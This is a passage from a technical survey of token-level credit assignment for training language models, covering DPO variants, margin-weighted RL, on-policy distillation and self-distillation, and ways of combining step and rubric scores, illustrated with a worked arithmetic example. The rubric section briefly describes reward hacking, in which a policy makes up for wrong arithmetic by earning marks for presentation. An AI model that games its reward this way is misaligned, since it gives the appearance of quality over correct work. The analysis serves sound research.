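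TDPO, an earlier method, instead adds the divergence between the reference model and the policy at each token position to the log-ratio. The loss then depends on how far the policy has drifted along each response, but TDPO doesn't score individual tokens for quality.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, change the preference model itself. Their method, TBPO, applies Bradley–Terry at every position $t$, comparing the $t$-th token of the preferred response with the $t$-th token of the other:

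$$P(y^w_t\succ y^l_t)=\sigma\big(S(s^w_t,y^w_t)-S(s^l_t,y^l_t)\big).$$

$S$ is either the expected reward after the token or its advantage. The two tokens follow different text, so the loss also corrects for how promising each response looked before its token. Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimising the loss gives the best policy for every partial text, if preferences work this way.

That is a strong assumption for reasoning. When B is preferred to C, the wrong 6 in B counts as better than the correct 4 in C. One extra word at the start of a response shifts every later comparison by one position. The comparisons stop at the end of the shorter response, so they can leave out the longer one's final answer.

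The table compares each method with ordinary DPO on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test general instruction-following, and their scores are the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to GPT-4's. GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems. Training data and set-ups differ, so only the change within each cell is informative.

| Method | Source of the token-level signal | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
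|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | drift at each position | 46.0 → 40.2 | 35.9 → 34.0 | 74.2 → 75.1 |
| T-REG | reference model with two rewriting prompts | 46.0 → 51.1 | 35.9 → 40.3 | – |
| TGDPO | an earlier DPO model | 40.8 → 42.5 | 36.2 → 40.5 | – |
| TBPO | the response label, applied at each position | – | – | 74.2 → 79.2 |
| Se-DPO | the policy during training | 40.8 → 50.6 | 36.2 → 43.3 | – |

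The TDPO figures come from reruns by Zhou and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues. Se-DPO has the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, but it lowered the model's score on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, from 7.9 to 6.9, while DPO raised it to 8.2. The Se-DPO paper's figures for DPO and TGDPO are identical to those in *TGDPO*, so Zhao and colleagues probably reused them.

TBPO's gain of about five points on GSM8K is the most relevant to reasoning. Each score has a standard error of just over one point, and TBPO gained a similar amount on Mistral 7B. GSM8K scores depend only on the final answer, so the gain doesn't show whether the reasoning also improved.

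### Weighting tokens by uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, the simplest way to vary credit across tokens is by how uncertain the policy was at each one, usually measured by entropy. The policy is confident about most tokens in a response, so it seems reasonable to concentrate the reward on positions where it might have chosen differently. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shenzhi Wang's team found in 2025 that training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy maintained or improved accuracy.

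Entropy also counts long tails of unlikely tokens. If the policy gives 4, 6 and 3 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80. If it gives one token 0.9 and a hundred others 0.001 each, the entropy is almost the same, 0.79, although the choice is hardly in doubt. Liu and colleagues therefore use the *margin*, the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Their method, MCPO, turns the margin $M$ into a score $h$ that is 0 when $M\ge0.9$, 1 when $M\le0.3$, and proportional in between. A token's advantage is then

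$$A_{i,t}=A_i\,\frac{w_{i,t}}{\operatorname{mean}_{t'}(w_{i,t'})},\qquad w_{i,t}=4^{\,\operatorname{sign}(A_i)\,h_{i,t}}.$$

A close call gets extra credit in a good response and less blame in a bad one, while the average advantage stays at $A_i$.

Each solution to Ann's problem has 15 tokens, counting every number and symbol as one. Suppose the only token with a narrow margin is the result of the division, at 0.5. In A and B, that token gets an advantage of +2.29 and every other token gets +0.91. In C and D, it gets −0.41 and the others get −1.04, so D's wrong 3 is now the least penalised token in the response. Across the four solutions, the 4 gets a total of +1.88, the 6 gets +2.29 and the 3 gets −0.41, so the wrong 6 still gets the most credit.

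More rollouts fix this, as they do for plain GRPO, but the weights don't contribute to the correction. The margin is the same whichever token the policy goes on to write. Suppose a token leads to success with probability $q$, and the success rate before it was $v$. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $w_+$ and $w_-$ the weights at this position in good and bad responses. Ignoring small differences in the mean weight between responses, the token's average push, relative to the alternatives, is

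$$\frac{(q-v)\,\big[(1-\mu)w_++\mu w_-\big]}{\sigma}.$$

The bracket is always positive, so the direction depends only on whether $q$ exceeds $v$, as before. Weighting by margin or entropy changes how quickly the policy learns at a position but not, on average, which token it learns to prefer.

Plain GRPO already concentrates its updates on uncertain tokens. Each unit of advantage raises the score of a token with a probability of 0.99 by only 0.01 units, compared with 0.8 for a token with a probability of 0.2. MCPO's main effect may therefore be to penalise failed attempts less at tokens where the policy was uncertain.

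In experiments on competition mathematics, MCPO beat GRPO in all eight pairs of runs. The average score rose from 29.4 to 35.9 for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 23.0 to 27.8 for one with 4 billion. The answers also became two to three times longer, and across runs, models that wrote longer answers scored higher. The largest gains came in comparisons with two GRPO runs that had settled on very short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens. The researchers ran no control that gave random tokens the extra credit, and they say their results don't show whether it matters which tokens get it.

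A third kind of statistic compares a token's probability with and without some extra text in the prompt. T-REG uses rewriting instructions as the extra text. *Self-Distilled RLVR* uses a reference solution, which adds information the verdict didn't contain, and the model in effect acts as its own teacher. Entropy and margins add no outside information and only divide up a verdict that carries at most one bit.

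### Restarting from the middle of a response

The alternative is to collect more verdicts. The trainer can estimate the success rate at any point in a response by sampling completions from there, as with Monte Carlo step labels. Doing this before and after a piece of text gives its advantage:

$$\hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

VinePPO (2024), which Liu and colleagues list among methods of this kind, replaces PPO's critic with such estimates. Returning to an earlier point and continuing from there is also called a *reset*.

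Restarting from points within the response provides information that no weighting of the original response could. If the policy reaches £12 in 18 of 20 attempts after writing 4 and in 1 of 20 after writing 6, those 40 answers are evidence about the division. However, restarting takes a lot of computation. For a response of 10,000 tokens, restarting eight times from each of 20 evenly spaced points means writing about 800,000 more tokens, or 80 times the original response. Restarting at every token would be impractical, so the credit usually covers a step or a longer segment, and every token within it gets the same value.

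The extra verdicts are still about final answers, so B's false multiplication would again get a high score.

### When a restart reveals a token's effect

Zhang's survey of credit assignment sets out two results on what can be learned about a token's effect. The first is positive. If the trainer can restore the exact state $s$ before a token, it can measure the effect of writing $a$ instead of $a'$ there:

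$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a'].$$

This method compares the average rewards when the same policy continues from the same state after each of the two tokens. Everything before the token is identical, so with enough attempts any difference in the averages must come from the token. The result applies only to that policy, and a policy better at catching its mistakes would have a smaller $\Delta$ between the 4 and the 6.

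For plain reasoning, restoring the state is easy because the state is just the text so far. For an agent, the state may also include files, web pages or a database that the agent has changed. Restoring the text doesn't undo those changes, so the trainer also needs a snapshot of the environment.

The second, negative result is that without restarts, it may be impossible to tell from the text of a response even whether a token helped or hurt. The 4 in solution A has an advantage of +0.26 under the success rates used so far. A second policy could give every token of solution A the same probability as the first policy does, but always correct a wrong division and reach £12. Its overall success rate would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93, so the same 4 would have an advantage of −0.03.

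Both policies produce the same text. If they also give the unchosen tokens the same probabilities, their entropy and margin match at every position. They differ only in what would have happened after a different choice. Any rule that calculates credit from this one response must give the 4 the same credit in both cases, so the credit will have the wrong sign in one of them.

A rule for assigning credit to tokens can still do well on average if it has learned from many responses how similar choices usually turn out. A critic works this way, and ideally DPO's implicit reward does too. How well any such rule works has to be tested by experiment.

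### Do the weights find errors?

Most of the evidence for token-level weighting is benchmark scores, which can improve for other reasons. An ideal test would mark the errors in a set of responses and check whether the token weights single them out. It would also train a second model with the same token weights shuffled among the tokens, to see whether it matters which tokens get which weights.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to the first part, with three examples. In one, the prompt asked for only the first letter of "Test" to be capitalised, but DPO gave a positive reward to an answer entirely in capitals. In another, DPO rewarded a wrong answer where the right one was "one dog". In the third, it failed to reward a correct answer of 4. T-REG got the sign of the reward right in all three. Because the examples illustrate T-REG's strengths, they are weak evidence of how often DPO goes wrong,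 but they show that DPO's implicit reward can favour the mistaken token. The salary example in *From r to Q* shows the opposite. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative results on credit assignment and knew of no benchmark for token rewards.

One result in *TGDPO* suggests that the exact weights may matter little. Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models. The weaker model had win rates of 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 41.7 and 30.4 for the stronger one. TGDPO scored 42.8 and 34.3 with the weaker model's rewards, and 43.9 and 34.3 with the stronger model's. *TGDPO* presents this as robustness. It could mean that both models' rewards were picking out the important tokens, or that the method helps for a reason unrelated to which tokens it favours. Repeating the test with shuffled weights would distinguish the two explanations.

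T-REG's gains also depend on scaling its extra term by DPO's weight for each pair. With the same token scores but without this scaling, its win rate on Arena-Hard was 35.1%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 35.9%.

*Se-DPO* performs much better with live weights than with weights frozen at the end of warm-up. But by default the warm-up covers only 4% of training, when the policy has barely moved and its implicit rewards are mostly noise, so the frozen weights are a weak baseline. Zhao and colleagues also find that the tokens with the highest weights aren't simply those whose rewards fluctuate most. This rules out one way the weights could be useless, but it doesn't show that they fall on mistakes.

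Researchers could already run a direct test in mathematics by adding up the token rewards within each paragraph of a ProcessBench solution and checking whether the score drops at the first error that the human experts marked. If the rewards measure progress, the score should drop at errors like D's wrong division but not at errors like B's "6 × 2 = 8".

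## Token-level feedback from a teacher model

A second model can add information that weights based on entropy or margins lack. In *on-policy distillation*, the policy (the student) writes responses, and a stronger model (the teacher) scores every token in them.

### How on-policy distillation works

One round of training has four stages:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token, based on the prompt and the student's text up to that point. The teacher writes nothing itself.
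3. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities becomes the token's advantage:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

4. The training algorithm updates the student with the policy gradient, and the student writes new responses.

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. At the division in Ann's problem, the student writes 4 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.1. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the 4 gets an advantage of log(0.98/0.7) = +0.34, the 6 gets −3.00 and the 3 gets −2.30. The average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.59. Its negative, 0.59, is the *reverse KL divergence* between the two models at that position, which is zero when they agree.

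The wrong 6 gets this penalty even in solution B, which ends in the right answer. The teacher would also give 8 a low probability after "6 × 2 =", so B's false multiplication is penalised too, whereas methods based on final answers rewarded it. In D, the teacher would give high probabilities to 6 after "3 × 2 =" and 14 after "20 − 6 =", so those valid steps score close to zero. If the teacher is good at arithmetic, its scores therefore roughly measure validity. A teacher that usually corrects mistakes might write "wait" after "12 ÷ 3 = 6", in which case the student is also penalised at the next token for continuing without a correction.

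Thinking Machines gives a real example in which a student model with 4 billion parameters answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model that solves the problem, penalised the tokens that began the phrases that led the student astray. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the arithmetic before it. Outcome feedback would have judged only the final answer.

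Each score covers one token and ignores any later disagreements that the token leads to. Thinking Machines tried including later tokens and saw no improvement. Because the scores don't depend on how the response ends, training can use unfinished responses. The teacher scores the text in one pass, which is much faster than writing it. However, Yang and colleagues point out that the two models must share a vocabulary, since otherwise the teacher has no probability for the student's tokens.

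Thinking Machines calls the signal "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. A policy that answered every problem with "Thank you." would score badly. But as *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) notes, the score measures the student's distance from the teacher, not whether the teacher is correct.

### Where the teacher comes from

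Thinking Machines cites a comparison of two training methods from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Both methods started from a model that had already learned from a teacher's written responses and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

The 1,800 hours don't include the time spent producing the teacher. A developer who already has a strong teacher can ignore that time or spread it over many students, but a developer training the best model in its field has no such teacher.

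In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in under 10 steps. Because distillation also used shorter responses and smaller batches, it took 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning. In a variation, the student trained on 5,120 responses to a single problem and roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024. But the copy could learn this quickly only because of the earlier 70 steps of reinforcement learning, which Thinking Machines describes as a search for better strategies. It describes distillation as a shortcut for learning a strategy once the search has found it.

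In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a training recipe for developers with few checkable problems. They first train a large teacher model with GRPO, using the sparse reward there because a large model explores better. They then use dense feedback to compress what the teacher has learned into a small student model meant for deployment. The student trains on the teacher's written responses as a warm-up before on-policy distillation.

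The warm-up brings the student and teacher models closer. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the token's advantage is −12.2. A few such tokens can dominate an update.

The scores below are for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, and every run draws on the same pool of labelled problems:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
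| GRPO on the student | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Distillation from an off-the-shelf 8B teacher | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Distillation from the 8B teacher after GRPO | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| The same, without the warm-up | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| The same, with only the warm-up | 76.0 | 22.4 |

Learning from a larger teacher beat training the student on its own sparse rewards only after the teacher had been trained with GRPO. Before that training, the off-the-shelf 8B model teaching the small student and a 70B Llama model teaching an 8B one both produced worse results than sparse rewards. The standard errors on MATH-500 are slightly below one point, so the evidence for the warm-up is weaker than the evidence for training the teacher. The runs use the same labelled data but different amounts of compute, and training an 8B teacher takes more compute than training the small student directly.

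Sparse rewards also became more useful to the student after distillation. In a version that held back half the problems from distillation, GRPO on that half raised the distilled student's MATH-500 score from 75.4 to 78.5. Further training on problems it had already seen raised the score only to 75.7.

### A model that teaches itself

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which doesn't need a stronger model. SDPO relies on the fact that a model can often recognise a mistake after seeing an error message, even if it couldn't avoid making it.

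The policy writes a response $y$ to a question $x$ and receives some feedback in words, $f$. This can be the output of a failed program, such as a division by zero on line 73, or a successful attempt at the same question from the same group. The same model then reads the question and the feedback and recomputes the probability of every token in the *original* response. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this role the self-teacher. The loss is

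$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed and moves the student's towards them. Each possible next token $k$ at position $t$ gets its own advantage:

$$A_t(k)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(k\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(k\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

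In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n", without the corrected code. Most tokens keep roughly the same probability, and the change is mainly in the part of the range that needs correcting.

For Ann's problem, suppose D is the failed response and A is the successful one. With A in the prompt, the probabilities of 4, 6 and 3 after "12 ÷ 3 =" might change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The advantages are +0.33, −2.30 and −2.30. The update makes 4 more likely even though D never contained it. A negative GRPO advantage would lower the probability of 3 without indicating which token should replace it.

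SDPO generates no extra text, since re-scoring takes one pass, but it needs a slowly changing self-teacher. When the self-teacher changed as fast as the student, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. The best accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen self-teacher and 49.3% with one that followed a moving average of the student.

The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. Training and testing used the same problems, though training used only half of each problem's test cases.

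### Separating richer feedback from finer credit

SDPO differs from GRPO in what the feedback contains and in how finely the update varies, so the 7.6-point gap could come from either. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two by keeping the feedback the same and making the scores coarser:

| Version | Feedback | Scores at each position | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO, vocabulary entries | text | one for each of the student's 100 most likely tokens | 1 |
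| SDPO, tokens | text | one, for the student's most likely token | 2 |
| SDPO, averaged | text | the same single number throughout the response | 3 |
| GRPO | pass or fail | the same single number throughout the response | 4 |

The three SDPO versions use the same feedback, so the differences between them come from granularity. The averaged version has the same granularity as GRPO, so the difference between those two comes from the feedback. Both effects were significant, so richer feedback and finer credit assignment each help.

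Suppose the wrong 3 in Solution D has an advantage of −2.30 and the other 14 tokens have zero. Averaging gives all 15 tokens an advantage of −0.15. The push against the 3 becomes 15 times weaker, and the valid "3 × 2 = 6" gets the same push.

The average still gives the student more information than a fail does. It is close to zero if the feedback barely changes the model's probabilities and strongly negative if it changes many of them, so it can rank failed responses. With error messages, it is also available when every response in the group fails, a case where GRPO provides no learning signal.

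The version that scores whole vocabularies has an advantage when the student makes an unlikely mistake. If the student wrote the 3 with a probability of 0.1, its most likely token was the 4. The token version scores only the most likely token, so it gives the 3 no score of its own. Scoring 100 candidates covers the mistake, the correction and the other wrong option. The token version also differs slightly from on-policy distillation by Thinking Machines, which scores the token that the student wrote.

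A separate comparison varied the feedback itself. These are the student's accuracies after 60 training steps:

| Feedback in the self-teacher's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Program output | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's failed attempt | 44.5% |

GRPO also uses successful attempts, in that it compares them with failures in the same group. Program output, by contrast, is new information, and adding it raised accuracy by almost six points. Including the failed attempt in the prompt did harm because the self-teacher tended to stay close to it. Before training, 30% of the self-teacher's own solutions produced the same output as the failed attempt when the prompt included that attempt, compared with 10% when it didn't.

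Textual feedback can also teach a model about problems it has never solved. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine problems that it had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling. On average, SDPO needed fewer attempts than repeated sampling on five of the problems and more on the other four.

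### Results on new problems

The ablation has the same weakness as the main result, because it tests models on the problems they were trained on. Its ranking of the methods reflects how well a model learns those problems, which may not reflect how well the model learns to program.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the main comparison with separate problems for training and testing. They trained each model for 200 steps with four random seeds. These are the changes in accuracy on the new problems, in percentage points:

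| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the training problems, SDPO improved Qwen3-8B by 23.1 points on test cases used in training and by 18.4 points on unseen ones. The model had learned solutions to these problems that also passed new tests, but this didn't help with other problems. SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions per problem than GRPO. After 80 steps, SDPO was ahead on the training problems, as in the original paper, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen3 models after about 160 steps.

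Results on science questions were similar. Hübotter and colleagues had reported that SDPO beat GRPO by 70.2% to 66.6% across science and tool-use tasks, on separate test questions from the same subjects. In the replication, the two methods scored about the same on the training subject. But training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it by about 1 point.

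The granularity ablation is good evidence that finer scores transfer the feedback into the model more efficiently, although no one appears to have repeated it on new problems. It does not show whether the model should absorb that feedback so completely.

### Why the self-teacher can mislead

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased. The noise in GRPO's scores averages out, but SDPO moves the policy towards whatever the model would write after seeing the feedback, which may not raise expected reward.

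On Qwen3-8B, Adhinarta and colleagues compared the updates from GRPO and from SDPO, a self-distillation method, with the direction that GRPO estimated would raise reward on new problems. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one, was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. SDPO's updates were also far more consistent between runs than GRPO's, so more rollouts would do little to correct SDPO's direction.

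Yang and colleagues explain part of the bias. Suppose a problem has two good solutions that begin with different words. If the reference solution in the prompt uses one of them, the self-teacher gives that opening a probability of 0.99, and if it uses the other, 0.01. The student can't see which solution the prompt contains, so the best it can do is 0.5, which leaves a divergence of about 0.64 at that token however long it trains. In general,

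$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}^{*}+I(Y_t;R\mid X,Y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{*}$ is the part of the loss that the student can remove. The other term is the mutual information between the next token $Y_t$ and the reference solution $R$, given the question and the text so far. Once the student has removed most of $\mathcal{L}^{*}$, individual updates mainly push it to guess which solution the prompt contained. A separate teacher that sees only the question doesn't cause this problem.

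A teacher that has seen the answer also has little reason to write "wait" or "hmm", so SDPO trains the student to stop writing them. Hübotter and colleagues present this as a benefit. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 instances of "Wait", and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that suppressing expressions of doubt too strongly can substantially worsen reasoning, even if all the training responses are correct. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base's score fell to zero within 20 steps of SDPO training on mathematics. Shorter reasoning may suit a multiple-choice question better than a long derivation in which the model has to catch its own mistakes.

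SDPO can also spread flawed positives. When a response has the right answer, the self-teacher's prompt presents that same response as the correct solution. The self-teacher would therefore score B with B's own text in its prompt, and would probably make the wrong 6 more likely. B could also be used as the successful attempt for correcting C and D.

Weak models are also worse at using feedback in a prompt. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its lead over GRPO on the Qwen3 models grew with model size. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted average of the two methods' advantages, with a weight of 0.9 for GRPO and 0.1 for SDPO. This helped the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, but did slightly worse than SDPO alone on the stronger ones.

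The information in the prompt may also matter less than it seems. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a related method, gives the self-teacher a reference solution. It also turns on the self-teacher's thinking mode, a setting in which Qwen3 models reason at length, while the student has it off. Adhinarta and colleagues changed these separately and tested the student on three mathematics competitions with thinking off:

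| Self-teacher for Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 19.3 |
| Thinking on, correct reference solution | 33.1 |
| Thinking on, solution to a different problem | 33.2 |
| Thinking on, no solution | 44.6 |
| Thinking off, correct reference solution | 19.5 |

The student had learned to reason as if thinking were on, and the reference solution contributed nothing. Few papers on token-level credit include a control like the swapped solutions. Without it, the improvement from 19.3 to 33.1 would look like the result of good credit assignment.

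### Combining a teacher with a verifier

A separate teacher can mislead the student as well. It may give a high probability to a plausible but wrong solution, so that distillation barely discourages it, or a low probability to a correct solution that takes an unusual route. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use a verifier to decide when to trust the teacher. Let $L_T$ and $L_S$ be the log-probabilities that the teacher and the student give a whole response, and $A$ its GRPO advantage. The method distils from a response only if

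$$(A>0\ \text{and}\ L_T>L_S)\quad\text{or}\quad(A\le 0\ \text{and}\ L_T<L_S).$$

Training therefore uses a good response only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a bad response only if the teacher assigns it a lower one.

With a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the filter raised the average over six benchmarks from 44.0 to 46.9 with short responses, and from 50.9 to 53.7 with long ones. Distillation still made the student worse at following instructions. With short responses, its score fell from 52.1 before training to 46.3 with ordinary distillation and 48.6 with the filter.

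The filter assumes that the teacher is wrong whenever it disagrees with the verifier, but the teacher is right about solution B. It assigns low probabilities to the false division and multiplication. Ordinary distillation would have penalised these errors, but the filter makes training skip B because its advantage is positive. Another problem arises when every answer in a group is right. All the advantages are then zero, which the filter counts as bad, so the student learns only from the correct responses to which the teacher assigns lower probability, even though the filter was supposed to protect those responses.

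In Yang and colleagues' Self-Distilled RLVR, the teacher affects only the size of each update. The method raised a model's average on five visual reasoning benchmarks by 4.69 points, and 200 training steps gave a better result than 400 steps of GRPO. *DiffGate* (2026) uses the verifier to select failed responses and gives the student token-level guidance only within those. *Verify Before You Distill* has the teacher attempt each problem, checks its answers, and then chooses between distillation and GRPO for that prompt. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the verifier to set how strongly the student follows the teacher on each prompt.

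Suppose the teacher gives the wrong 6 in solution B a lower probability than the student does. The methods would treat it differently:

| Method | What the verifier decides | Teacher's effect on B's wrong 6 |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | nothing | lowers it |
| Reward-gated distillation | which responses to distil from | none |
| Self-Distilled RLVR | the direction of each update | slows its rise |
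| DiffGate | which failed responses get guidance | none |
| Verify Before You Distill | whether to use the teacher for a prompt | lowers it, if the teacher solves the problem |

Checking the teacher's own answers means the teacher can still correct B, because the student's right answer doesn't override the teacher's token scores. This check requires extra attempts by the larger model, and the teacher can pass it with a right answer that it reached through flawed reasoning.

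## How combining judgments into one number hides errors

When a developer combines a teacher with a verifier, the verifier's reward for solution B's answer can cancel the teacher's penalty for the wrong 6 in that solution. Training can hide errors in the same way whenever it combines judgments, whether they cover different steps, apply different criteria or come from different judges.

### Combining the steps of one response

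Suppose a PRM labels every step of the four pens solutions correctly, and the developer needs one reward per response.

| Solution | Answer | Mean step score | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

The mean doesn't show where an error occurs, so C and D tie although C goes wrong at the end and D at the start. The minimum shows that a response contains an error, but not where it is or how many there are. Using the last step's score gives both B and D full marks, in D's case because 20 − 6 = 14 is a valid subtraction.

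Developers often add step scores to the answer check. With equal weights on the answer and the mean step score, A gets 1, B gets 0.67, and C and D get 0.33 each. The group mean is 0.58, so B's advantage under GRPO is +0.30, and training reinforces both of B's wrong steps even though the PRM detected them.

More weight on the steps can reverse this. If the steps have weight $w$ and the answer has $1-w$, B's score minus the group mean is $0.5-5w/6$, so B falls below the mean only when $w$ is above 0.6. When $w$ is above 0.75, B also scores less than C and D, so the policy is rewarded more for a wrong answer with one bad step than for a right answer with two. Both thresholds hold only for simple cases like this one, and the first changes with the other responses in the group.

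Multiplying the answer score by the minimum step score removes the need to choose a weight. It gives A a reward of 1 and the others 0, and B's advantage becomes −0.58. In the pens example, the minimum step score alone would give the same rewards, but the answer check is still necessary in general, because a response such as "Thank you." contains no invalid step. Multiplying also makes rewards rarer. If a policy gets the right answer 20% of the time and half of those responses contain an invalid step, 17% of groups of eight responses contain no right answer, but 43% contain no fully correct response and so produce no update.

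A mean step score hides an error more easily in a longer response. In a 50-step solution, one fatal error lowers the mean by only 2%. This small drop can still give a strong training signal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven responses score 1 and the eighth scores 0.98, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. But larger variation from other sources can hide the error. For example, if the judge wrongly flags 2% of good steps, the mean score of a correct 50-step solution has a standard deviation of about 0.02, as large as the drop from the fatal error.

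With the same judge, the minimum is nearly unusable. The judge flags no steps in a correct 50-step solution with probability $0.98^{50}\approx0.36$, so the minimum rejects about 64% of correct solutions. Accepting 90% of them would require a judge that wrongly flags only about 0.2% of good steps. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they cluster in a few solutions, the minimum rejects fewer correct solutions.

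If a step counts as wrong only when two independent readings flag it, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.04% and the minimum rejects 2% of correct 50-step solutions. But this doubles the amount of judging, and a judge that catches a real error 90% of the time in a single reading catches it only 81% of the time when both readings must flag it.

PURE's softened minimum lies between the mean and the hard minimum, but it still produces one number for the whole response. The training algorithm has to give each step its own advantage to preserve information about where an error occurred.

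### Combining the criteria in a rubric

A rubric is a checklist of things that a good response should do. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the developer combines the marks into a reward. This lets reinforcement learning use tasks without an answer key, and it can also add judgments of the reasoning where there is one. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the standard formula is

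$$R=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for behaviour to avoid. Clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Here is a made-up rubric for Ann's problem, applied to a bare version of A and a well-presented version of B:

| Criterion | Weight | A, bare | B, well presented |
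|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the number of lots correctly | 3 | yes | no |
| Gives 12 as the final answer | 3 | yes | yes |
| States the currency | 1 | no | yes |
| Explains each line | 1 | no | yes |
| Checks the answer | 1 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 6/9 | 6/9 |

The judge gets every mark right, yet the two responses earn the same reward because B's marks for presentation make up for those it loses for its wrong division. Presentation is usually easier to learn than arithmetic. When a policy learns to recover lost reward this way, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls it reward hacking.

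One remedy is to group criteria so that they count only if the response meets all of them. Grouping the first two would leave A at 6/9 and lower B to 3/9. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and uses a gate that sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more. B would then get nothing for its presentation. But a gate, like the minimum, is sensitive to the judge's mistakes, since wrongly failing a response on one essential criterion removes its whole reward. It also gives a response that almost passes the same score as one that fails every criterion.

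The strictest rule rewards only responses that meet every criterion. If a policy meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently, only 11% of its responses receive any reward, and 40% of groups of eight responses contain none that do. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a choice between the sparse rewards this rule produces and the ambiguous rewards that come from scoring the share of criteria met. Neither method was consistently better in its experiments. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, a small Llama model scored 76.2% with the strict rule and 68.2% with the share, while a Qwen3 model did slightly better with the share, at 84.3% against 83.0%. *RVPO* (2026) offers a compromise, a soft minimum over the criteria with a coefficient that moves it between the plain average and the hard minimum.

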